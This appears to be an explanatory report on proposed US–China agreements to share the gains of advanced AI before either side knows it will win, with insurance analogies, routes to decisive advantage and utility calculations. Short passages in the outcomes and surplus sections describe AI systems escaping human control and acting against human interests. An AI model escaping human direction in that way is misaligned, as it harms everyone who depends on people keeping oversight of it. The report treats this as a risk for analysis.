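# Power-sharing agreements between the major AI powers before it is known who will win

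## What is the proposed agreement?

In a power-sharing agreement over artificial intelligence (AI), two rival powers promise each other a fixed share of whatever the technology brings, and they do so before either knows which of them will come out ahead. The usual example is the United States and China. Suppose both governments expect AI to let one of them eventually dominate the other, and each puts its own chances at about even. Without an agreement, one would end up with nearly everything and the other with nearly nothing. An agreement would spare each the risk of getting nearly nothing, in return for giving up the chance of getting nearly everything. Proponents think both governments should prefer the agreement and conclude it early, since a power that has already won has little reason to sign.

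The example assumes that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others even if they resist. Ordinary military superiority is not enough, because a much weaker state with nuclear weapons can still do an attacker more damage than the attacker would accept. This limits what even the strongest countries can impose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI could remove that limit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage in which he writes that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. The lead would also have to last, because a loser that could catch up within ten years would have less to fear from losing and less to gain from an agreement.

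The usual explanation of how anyone could get so far ahead is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. AI systems do part of the work of designing their successors, the successors do more of it and do it better, and decades of progress happen within a few years. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months could then be the difference between having systems of roughly human ability and having substantially superhuman ones. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, and the agreement matters only to a government that thinks it has a real chance of happening.

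### The comparison with house insurance

Home insurance is a deal of this form. Most homeowners pay more in premiums over a lifetime than they get back, because the insurer has to cover its costs and make a profit. They buy the policy anyway because losing the house would hurt far more than paying the premiums. Economists call this risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average because each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A family may need its first $100,000 for housing but could do without what its tenth $100,000 buys.

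A homeowner without insurance will probably keep her house but may lose it to a fire. Her certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount of wealth that she would value exactly as much as this gamble. If she is risk-averse, it is lower than the gamble's average value, and the gap measures how strongly she dislikes the risk. An insurer can therefore offer her a safe position that she prefers to the gamble and still expect to make a profit. A government facing a rising rival also has a certainty equivalent, at least in principle. This is the guaranteed share of the future that it would value exactly as much as its gamble between winning nearly everything and losing nearly everything.

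A homeowner and an insurer have something to trade only while lightning might or might not strike the house. Once it has struck, no insurer will cover the damage, and if the homeowner knew it never would, she would not pay for cover. Fin Moorhouse uses this example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a paper of 13 March 2026 from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress. The paper works out the US–China agreement in some detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work.

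The comparison with home insurance is loose in places. An insurance company holds thousands of policies and can easily absorb the loss from one fire. The United States and China have no such insurer and would have to insure each other. Mutual insurance, which Moorhouse also offers as a comparison, is a closer parallel because members pay into a common fund that compensates whichever of them suffers a loss. A homeowner can also sue an insurer that refuses to pay, whereas no court could make a government that already dominated the world hand over half of it.

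### The Forethought paper

Moorhouse argues that waiting is risky because some deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, and they become less feasible as people learn more. In his sketch of a future without early deals, one major power eventually pulls ahead, by which time it is too late to negotiate, and the losers end up with nothing. Many people who think about advanced AI believe societies should put off long-lasting decisions until they know more about the world after an intelligence explosion and have had time to reflect on their values. Moorhouse accepts that deciding early risks making lasting choices without that knowledge and reflection.

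His case for a US–China agreement assumes that both governments are risk-averse about their share of future resources, understand that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage without an agreement, and put the same odds on which side it will be. Under those conditions, he argues, there is always some guaranteed division of resources that both would prefer to taking their chances. Because they agree on the odds, neither government needs to think the other is making a mistake, as two people who bet against each other on a horse race normally do.

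Moorhouse uses even odds in the example for simplicity, not as a forecast. According to Forethought's summary of a later article, from October 2026, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That figure does not translate directly into a probability of winning, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming even odds. The argument also applies when the odds are uneven, with the division adjusted to match.

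Moorhouse compares the agreement between great powers with two other kinds of early deal, both of which he discusses mainly as contracts between individuals. One kind depends on how many resources there will be in total. In his example, Beth agrees to pay Bill if private owners can claim resources in space by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay Beth if they cannot. Bill minds risk less than Beth does, so he gains on average while she is protected against the poorer future. Farmers make a similar deal when they sell a harvest in advance at a fixed price to a speculator, who takes on the risk. Such deals work because the two parties value resources differently depending on how the world turns out. Two governments agreeing how to divide the future can both gain even if they have exactly the same attitude to risk.

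The last kind concerns which moral views turn out to be right. Adam promises to pay Annie if AI systems conclude, after long reflection, that moral realism is roughly correct, and Annie promises to pay Adam if they do not. Moral realism is the view that there are objective facts about right and wrong. Annie cares more about having resources if such facts exist, because her wish to do good depends on there being a fact about what is good. The two would struggle to agree today on who should settle the question, but Moorhouse suggests that they could name a future AI model as arbiter and agree on the wording of the question in advance.

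This report covers only the agreement between powers over their relative shares. Moorhouse guesses that it is the most promising of the three and the hardest to bring about. He adds that the same reasoning could apply to companies, coalitions or other states. Not everyone finds his classification useful. In a comment on the forum version of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also writes for Forethought, expressed some sympathy for the claim that certain deals must come early, but said that wise ones would probably look quite different from anything in the paper. He wondered whether the parties might fix only the general principles of exchange now and leave wiser people to interpret them later. That would ease the worry about deciding too soon, but it would give a government much less to count on than a stated share.

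### Earlier statements of the idea

The idea dates back to at least 2013, when Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, published *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay he revised until 2018. It describes two movements racing to control the first AGI. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and the other wants to end the suffering of the animals in them. Each has an even chance of winning and imposing its values on everything. Tomasik argued that both would do better to compromise, because the animal welfarists could remove the creatures that the ecologists care about least, and each side could then be certain of getting more than half of what it wanted.

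Part of the gain in this example comes from the two movements wanting different things, so it does not carry over fully to two governments that want the same territory or computing power. The rest comes from diminishing returns, as in the Forethought paper, because each movement satisfies its most important concerns first. Tomasik recognized that an agent who values twice the resources more than twice as highly would rather gamble than compromise. He thought such agents were rare but worth watching for. He tied the terms of a compromise to each side's chance of winning a fight, and noted that the political scientist James Fearon had made the same observation about war, where two fully informed states should always prefer a settlement to fighting. Tomasik thought it would be easiest to divide the future at the beginning, before anyone had sent out the first probes to settle space. His reasons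 were cheating and the difficulty of negotiating across great distances, not the later argument's central claim that the gain itself shrinks as the winner becomes clear.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to that claim in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, Bostrom held that collaboration on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities) should start early, while the parties don't yet know who will benefit more from it. He recognized that collaboration is also hardest to arrange then, because few people yet regard the project as important. In the meantime, he suggested, people could promote a "common good principle", under which anyone who develops superintelligence does so only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. This principle is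 a norm for everyone and doesn't name parties or allocate shares. Bostrom also thought that diminishing returns to resources would make fair outcomes easier to agree on than people expect, though returns might diminish less in future if resources could buy extra years of life and not just more entertainment than anyone has time for.

From the start, the proposal has faced what political scientists call a commitment problem, the difficulty of making an agreement that a side will still want to keep once it has become stronger. One member of the reading group wrote that everyone would support the principle before superintelligence existed, but whoever then gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the newsletter version of Moorhouse's paper, made a similar objection, replying that history is full of stronger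 parties breaking deals.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn made the comparison with insurance in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016). They borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their place in it. They argued that part of the veil is real for advanced AI because nobody is sure who will build it, when or where, although they conceded that some places are more likely than others. Since most actors are risk-averse about wealth, an "insurance-like scheme" that redistributed some of the gains would be to nearly everyone's advantage. They extended this reasoning to power by arguing that most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives and otherwise control none. This example about individuals does not establish whether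 governments feel the same way about power.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published a year before Moorhouse's paper, briefly describes a version of the agreement between the United States and China. The two states could in principle bind themselves to a deal that whichever of them won the race to superintelligence would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could accept this in advance because a guarantee of 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more to them than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. After the race, the winner would have no incentive to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the case to argue against leaving every problem except the safety of AI itself to future superintelligent advisers, because the opportunity for this agreement will have passed by the time those advisers exist.

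### Arms control, pauses and benefit-sharing

The proposed agreement resembles arms control, which limits the weapons that rivals hold while they remain rivals. The SALT and START treaties capped American and Soviet nuclear arsenals and used satellites and inspections to verify compliance, but they did not entitle either side to a share of anything. A power-sharing agreement might well need similar limits and inspections to protect each side's share.

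A power-sharing agreement settles who will hold what after the technology is developed and can let development continue, whereas a pause stops or slows it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty for a pause, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to keep anyone from advancing towards superintelligence. Some people who favour cooperation would much prefer a pause. Michael Dickens, in another comment on Forethought and finm's forum post, wrote that if the two countries are willing to cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus on how to do so safely. He would welcome a later agreement about what the superintelligence should do.

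Benefit-sharing gives others income or products from advanced AI, or access to it, but no control over it. It is easy to confuse with power-sharing because the parties can also promise it before anyone has won. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a proposal in which AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The usual argument for benefit-sharing also applies to people well beyond the two leading powers. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears part of the risk from it, and so in fairness should receive part of the gains.

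The missing control matters a great deal to a rival government, because a country that lives on payments from a dominant power depends on that power's continued willingness to pay. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), China threatens war over an American lead and then settles for checks that American development is moving slowly, possibly along with access to the previous generation of AI models or a direct economic benefit from American growth. Even then, the United States would keep the newest models to itself.

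## Could one country end up in control?

The argument for an early agreement assumes that, without one, either the United States or China will end up with nearly everything. Technological leads rarely produce that result, because rivals copy, buy, steal or reinvent what the leader has, and the gap closes after some years. A lead in AI would become a decisive strategic advantage only if it grew faster than rivals could close it and the leader could then use it to control a nuclear-armed country against its will.

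People who think one country could end up in control usually describe one of three routes. AI might speed up AI research until a small lead becomes a huge one, an AI-driven economy might outgrow all others, or new weapons might disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. The routes can combine, since faster research could supply the technology for both growth and weapons.

### AI that speeds up AI research

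Suppose two countries follow the same path in AI and one is six months behind. If capability, on some measure, doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose that AI does more and more of the research, so that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The leader is then twice as capable as the follower after 18 months, almost three times after 21 months and almost five times after 22 and a half. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader makes more and more progress in six months.

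Even this does not make the lead permanent. The follower reaches each level six months later, so to keep its lead, the leader has to stop its rival or take something the rival cannot get afterwards, while the gap is still wide. The acceleration also has to sustain itself, and the follower has to be unable to copy the leader's work in the meantime.

An intelligence explosion could turn modest leads in AI into decisive ones, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a GovAI paper of 28 September 2026 by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced models, and the paper suggests that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. It cites several company reports from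 2026 that AI was doing a growing part of AI research. In August, Anthropic said that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

Anthropic's figure measures how much of the work AI does, and research doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. The authors, who signed in a personal capacity, accept that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, as the Greek news site InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

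A group of economists tried to estimate how close the process is to sustaining itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI systems would keep speeding up AI progress even if nobody added researchers or chips. Their answer depends on three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
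- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

If the three multiply to more than 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If they multiply to less than 1, progress gradually stops unless people keep adding resources.

They put the first quantity at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The condition is then 1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1, where *r* is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. It holds if each point raises research productivity by more than roughly 15 per cent.

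The actual figure seems to be lower than 15 per cent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to software engineers was still in doubt. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent a point, and at 15 per cent they would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling works out at only about 4 per cent a point.

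These estimates are rough, and the number is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The economists therefore think that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, but do not rule out that it soon will. They also distinguish narrow from broad progress, since AI might improve very quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and software, but slowly at messier ones. Rapid progress only on checkable tasks would be less useful to a government that wanted to use AI to run a war or an economy.

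In the example above, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, capability would become infinite after 24 months. That is physically impossible, but many models of an intelligence explosion follow this pattern for at least part of the way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed for each cycle, in which better AI improves research and that research produces better AI, would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each cycle includes weeks of training and testing, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability would remain finite at every point in time. A six-month lead would still widen, but the follower would have longer to respond.

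### The gap in chips

Whether the follower can copy the leader depends partly on chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the computing power available for AI experiments triples each year. The United States has nine times as much computing power as China, so at that pace China would need two years to reach the present American level, and by then the United States would have more.

Chips may matter even more than this suggests. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have so far helped large AI systems much more than small ones. If that continues, a country short of chips could steal all of its rival's ideas and still be unable to make full use of them. The leader could also be held back, because its algorithms could improve faster than its chip supply and further progress would then have to wait for new chips. But researchers may have looked for algorithms suited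 to large systems because they expected to have large systems, in which case a country with fewer chips might look for algorithms suited to smaller systems.

Chinese researchers are already working around the shortage. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a test built at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute to make it easier to use AI to write low-level software for Huawei's chips. Better low-level software gets more work out of each chip, which is valuable to a country that export controls prevent from buying the best ones. It also gives the follower its own feedback loop, in which AI helps improve the software that AI runs on. Capabilities can also spread through open models, which anyone can download and adapt. CNAS's newsletter of 2 September 2026 describes China's open models as increasingly capable.

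### An economy that outgrows all others

A country might not need an intelligence explosion to dominate. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, and its growth rate can rise as it gets larger. The country that starts first would then pull further and further ahead, by the same arithmetic as in AI research. The essay does not address whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

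A lead would have to last much longer on this route, because factories and power stations take time to build. How long depends on how fast economies grow. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, suggested that growth might reach tens of per cent a year and leave those behind far poorer within a decade at most. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first is about ten times as large after ten years. Other projections are much milder. In a growth model from RAND, an American policy research organization, an economy that embraced AI agents between 2025 and 2045 could grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year. If only one of two equal economies did so, it would be about twice as large after 20 years, which is a big advantage but far short of control over the other country.

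The most careful study of when such a gap closes and when it widens is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), also from RAND. It models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. The follower can counter this by imitating the leader and investing on its own. Because nobody knows how strong these forces are, Sytsma ran thousands of simulations. The follower caught up in some, but in others even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen even if AI didn't speed up AI research.

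In his model, the country that is behind can often delay or avoid the dominance that comes from wider use and reinvestment, and acting while the gap is small works much better than acting later. It can do little once an intelligence explosion is under way. The model assumes, however, that AI can replace human workers completely and that each country can deploy it reliably, and both assumptions make a runaway lead easier. In practice, countries have to find land, electricity and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

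A country with the most capable AI would also have to turn that capability into power, and it might fail. This is the main point of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A state with AGI would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than other means, and sometimes there might be no workable way to turn the technology into influence. Two of Stokes's recommendations show why a rival might not stay behind. He advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. China could make the same preparations against the United States.

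### Weapons that disable a deterrent

Economic size alone would not let one nuclear power give orders to another. For that, AI would have to give the country a decisive military advantage, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for such an advantage. First, the country's military capability would have to grow extremely fast, because slower growth would give other states time to build their own systems or attack the project before it was finished. Second, AI would have to undermine the other side's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

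Aschenbrenner expects both. He imagines impenetrable missile defences, millions of interceptors and billions of drones from rapidly multiplying robot factories. The political scientist James Fearon disputes the second condition in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet the United States cannot safely invade it.

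An attacker could escape this danger by destroying all of its opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could launch them. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. If there were 50 such targets and each attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 60 per cent, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. Nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, and Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the odds of an untested plan with thousands of uncertain steps, especially against a defender who added decoys.

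A near-perfect defence would also let a country escape nuclear deterrence, but it would have to stop more than missiles. Fearon points out that a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country's cities or use underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could in principle move its own into Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy ships.

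A cyberattack would probably not avoid these problems, even if one piece of software could disable a whole arsenal. Fearon expects the damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. A worried state could also disconnect more of its nuclear systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. Fearon is less confident that the effects would be so limited in conventional war. If only one side could disable the other's communications, it could have a great advantage for a while.

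The speed of AI progress matters most here, because a defender needs time to make these changes. If years of progress took place within months, a state might find its submarines exposed before it could move or replace them. But the leader would also need time to turn its designs into working weapons, build them in large numbers and train its forces to use them. The defender also has the easier task, since it only has to protect enough weapons to destroy a few cities. Fearon concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat deterrence, so his argument does not prove that deterrence would survive every possible technology. It does make the disarming of the United States or China the least plausible step in the story of a single winner.

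A losing country with nuclear weapons would probably keep its territory and government, but the weapons would not automatically give it a share of new industries or of resources in space. If most future wealth came from those, it could end up with a small fraction of the total. It might threaten war to get more. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the result depends on how much each side cares about the outcome as well as on how strong it is.

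### The four possible outcomes

This evidence does not show that AI competition must end with one country dominating. An agreement has to be judged against four outcomes that could follow without it: the United States dominates, China dominates, neither does, or humans lose control of the AI systems. The simple argument includes only the first two.

Even those two are ambiguous, since "the United States dominates" might mean that a president, a company or a small group of officials controls the most powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman think that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. Citizens of the winning country might therefore gain much less from its victory than they would expect.

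It is possible that neither country will dominate, because AI progress slows, the follower catches up (as it does in many of Sytsma's simulations), or nuclear deterrence holds. Stokes includes a phase in which both countries have AGI. A world without a dominant country would not necessarily be peaceful. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, so a government could attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. But neither side would have lost nearly everything to the other, and neither would have needed insurance against that. An agreement that applied only once one side dominated would never take effect, while one that divided future resources in all circumstances would bind two countries that might have done as well without it.

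Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts the chances at 30 per cent for American domination, 10 per cent for Chinese domination, 40 per cent for neither and 20 per cent for loss of control. Under the simple argument, the odds would be three to one in favour of the United States, although a single country wins in only 40 per cent of cases. Governments do not know the real numbers. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, RAND researchers have advised the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. A binding promise to share the future would rule out some of those options.

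Loss of control means that AI systems permanently escape human direction and act against human interests. Sytsma leaves this possibility out of his model, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. Katzke and Futerman argue that this risk should be considered together with the prospect of a single winner, because an AI system powerful enough to defeat every other military would also threaten the country that built it, and the very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave the least time to make the system safe. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that both governments may race anyway, because they would share the risk of extinction but only the winner would gain the benefits.

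If neither government controls the AI, a power-sharing agreement cannot compensate either country, because neither has anything to hand over, whatever share it promised. The agreement could help only by making loss of control less likely, and it could do harm by making it more likely.

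## Why would both sides prefer a guaranteed share?

Suppose for now that either the United States or China will dominate the other, and that nobody loses control of the AI systems. In an example from Forethought's paper, each country holds 10 units of resources today. The winner will hold 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. The units are arbitrary and could stand for computing power, energy or anything else a government wants more of. If the countries sign an agreement, they divide the 10,000 units between them.

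At even odds, a country that gambles will hold about 5,000 units on average, the same as it would get from an equal split. A government that cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. An agreement is better only if the government dislikes the risk of losing, or if the contest itself destroys something that an agreement would save. The Forethought model covers only the risk of losing.

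### What the gamble is worth

Moorhouse assumes that both governments value every tenfold increase in their resources equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. He therefore measures utility, the value a government places on what it has, as the base-10 logarithm of its resources. One unit has a utility of 0, 10 units have a utility of 1, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4.

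Let p be the probability that the United States wins if there is no agreement. It then has a chance p of a utility of 4 and otherwise gets 0, which averages 4p. China wins with probability 1 − p, so its average is 4(1 − p). The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount with the same utility, so for the United States it is the number r for which log10(r) = 4p. Reversing the logarithm gives:

- United States: 10^(4p)
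- China: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds both come to 10^2, or 100 units. Each government would take any guaranteed amount above 100 units over an even chance of 10,000, and an equal split would give it fifty times that minimum. Whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both sides have received their certainty equivalents is the surplus:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

Moorhouse calculates the surplus for four values of p. The other columns in the table follow from the same formulas.

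| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | US shares acceptable to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 1% to 99% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 40% to 99.97% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 63% to 99.98% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 91% to 99.99% |

The model does not determine who gets the surplus resources. At even odds, a side that received only 1 per cent would do about as well as it would by gambling, and any split that gives each side more than that is better for both, which leaves them a wide range to bargain over. When the United States is almost certain to win, it has little reason to give up more than a few per cent, and China would accept almost any share because its gamble is worth so little.

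### Which splits both would accept

Both sides can accept an equal split even when their odds of winning are far from equal. For a government with 5,000 units, winning all 10,000 would add only 0.3 to its utility, because it would only double its share, while losing would reduce its utility by 3.7. The government would therefore do better to gamble only if its chance of winning were above 3.7 out of 4, or about 92 per cent. The same applies to China, so both would accept an equal split when the American odds are between about 8 and 92 per cent.

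Both governments can prefer a guaranteed share even if they disagree about the odds. If each thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, at least one would be badly wrong, but both would still sign. This result depends on an equal split and logarithmic utility, and it would not hold if governments were much less averse to risk.

A split in proportion to the odds of winning is acceptable to any two risk-averse governments that agree on those odds. This follows from Jensen's inequality. If the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning all 10,000 units, a guaranteed 7,000 gives it the same average as the gamble, but without the risk. The same is true of a guaranteed 3,000 for China. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another example, a guaranteed 20 per cent. In the Forethought model, that share is 2,000 units, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only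 about 6 units.

There is also reason to doubt these numbers. According to the table, a United States with a 90 per cent chance of winning nearly everything would give that up for a guaranteed 40 per cent. It is hard to imagine many American presidents making that trade. Some acceptable deal exists as long as both sides are risk-averse, but the share each would accept depends on how risk-averse it is, and using a logarithm over a range of 10,000 to 1 makes the aversion very strong.

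### How much rests on the utility function

A square root also gives diminishing returns, but milder ones. With this function, 10,000 units have a utility of 100, 5,000 have about 71, and 1 unit has 1. Moorhouse uses a square root elsewhere in the paper, in an example where two people each have an even chance of getting 100 units or 25. One gets 100 when the other gets 25, so they can agree to split the 125 units equally and have 62.5 each. To each of them, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 56.25 units, so splitting gives them a combined surplus of 12.5 units, or a tenth of the total. The surplus in the US–China example is far larger, at 98 per cent, partly because the function there is less mild and partly because the loser here still has 25 units.

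He does not apply the square root to the two countries. The square-root and linear-utility figures in the rest of this section are original calculations. With a square root, the average utility of the American gamble is 100p + (1 − p), and squaring this gives the certainty equivalent. At even odds, the certainty equivalent is 50.5 squared, or about 2,550 units for each side, so the surplus is about 4,900, half of what it was with logarithms.

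The range of odds at which both sides would accept an equal split also shrinks, to between about 30 and 70 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the United States would demand at least 81 per cent of the resources instead of 40 per cent. With linear utility, where each unit is worth as much as the one before, the surplus is about zero and both sides would accept an equal split only at even odds.

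| Utility function | Surplus at even odds | American odds at which both accept an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9,800 | About 8% to 92% |
| Square root | About 4,900 | About 30% to 70% |
| Linear | About 0 | 50% only |

Much of the 98 per cent also depends on the modelling choice to give the loser exactly 1 unit. A losing country with nuclear weapons might keep much more. If it kept 1,000 of the 10,000 units and the winner got 9,000, the surplus at even odds would fall to 4,000 with logarithmic utility and 2,000 with square-root utility. If the loser kept nothing, its logarithmic utility would be minus infinity, and a government would accept any guaranteed amount, however small, to avoid even a slight chance of losing, which no government does in practice.

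One good argument for steeply diminishing returns, made by Bostrom and colleagues, is that a very large economy could satisfy many wishes with a small part of its output. They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other services, if the world economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. That growth would take only about six doublings. A government that mainly wanted its citizens to be rich and healthy could then get most of what it wanted from a small guaranteed share. The argument is much weaker for a government that wants to be stronger than its rival, because having half as much as the rival is equally dangerous however large the economy grows.

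### When neither side wins, or both lose

Suppose each country has a 25 per cent chance of victory, and there is a 50 per cent chance that neither gains a decisive strategic advantage and each ends up with 5,000 units anyway. With logarithmic utility, each country's average utility is half of 3.7 plus a quarter of 4, or about 2.85. The certainty equivalent rises from 100 units to about 707, so the surplus falls from 9,800 to about 8,586.

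That is a small fall for such a large change in the odds, because each government still has a one-in-four chance of losing nearly everything, and under logarithmic utility that chance largely determines the result. Under square-root utility the surplus falls much further, from about 4,900 to 2,650. How much this outcome matters therefore depends, again, on the uncertain choice of utility function.

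*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race with only two outcomes. It defends this simplification by arguing that any intermediate result can be replaced by a gamble between a very good result and a very bad one. For example, holding 5,000 units has the same utility on the logarithmic scale as a 92 per cent chance of winning everything. The substitution works for one country at a time, but not for both together. In the example above, each side's prospects are as good as a 71 per cent chance of winning. These chances add up to 142 per cent, so no single value of p can represent both.

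Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance that both countries lose everything, for example because AI systems escape human control, and that each country has a 40 per cent chance of winning. If losing everything counts as ending up with 1 unit, the gamble is worth only about 40 units to each side. If an agreement removed the danger, the surplus would be about 9,920 units.

This is barely more than 9,800, but only because the gamble was already worth so little. The value of the agreement is a better guide. An equal split is worth 5,000 units to each side if the agreement removes the risk that there will be nothing to divide. If that 20 per cent risk remains, the same split is worth as much as a guaranteed 910 units. Each side would still prefer the split to the gamble.

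A joint risk of 20 per cent is slightly high compared with what others assume. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of when countries might choose to halt work on superintelligence out of self-interest, uses 15 per cent. That figure is based on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those answers are consistent with many different averages, so 15 per cent is a guess, though a reasonable one.

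Counting extinction as 1 unit treats it as no worse than defeat, which is surely wrong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes the same simplification but notes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. This makes the logarithmic model a poor guide to how much extra danger an agreement could justify. In that model, a government facing a 50 per cent chance of defeat and no other danger would accept an equal split even if signing it created a 45 per cent chance of total catastrophe, because it so badly wants to avoid defeat.

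The outcomes can also be combined, using the previous section's example of a government that puts the chances at 30 per cent for American domination, 10 per cent for Chinese domination, 40 per cent for neither and 20 per cent for loss of control. Suppose both governments share this view, an agreement does nothing about loss of control, and each country would have 5,000 units if neither dominated. If both value resources logarithmically, the United States would need at least 22 per cent of the resources that remain under human control and China about 2 per cent, so an equal split would satisfy both. If they value resources by their square root, the minimums are 53 and 23 per cent, and the United States would turn down an equal split. A deal is still possible, but less than a quarter of the resources would be left to divide once both minimums were met.

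### What both would save by not fighting

These calculations give a risk-neutral government no reason to sign unless the agreement also removes some danger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) contains a more general version of that reason. Fearon asked why states ever fight when fighting is costly. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole amount. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each state ($50 minus $20). Any peaceful split that gives both more than $30 is better for both, even if neither minds risk.

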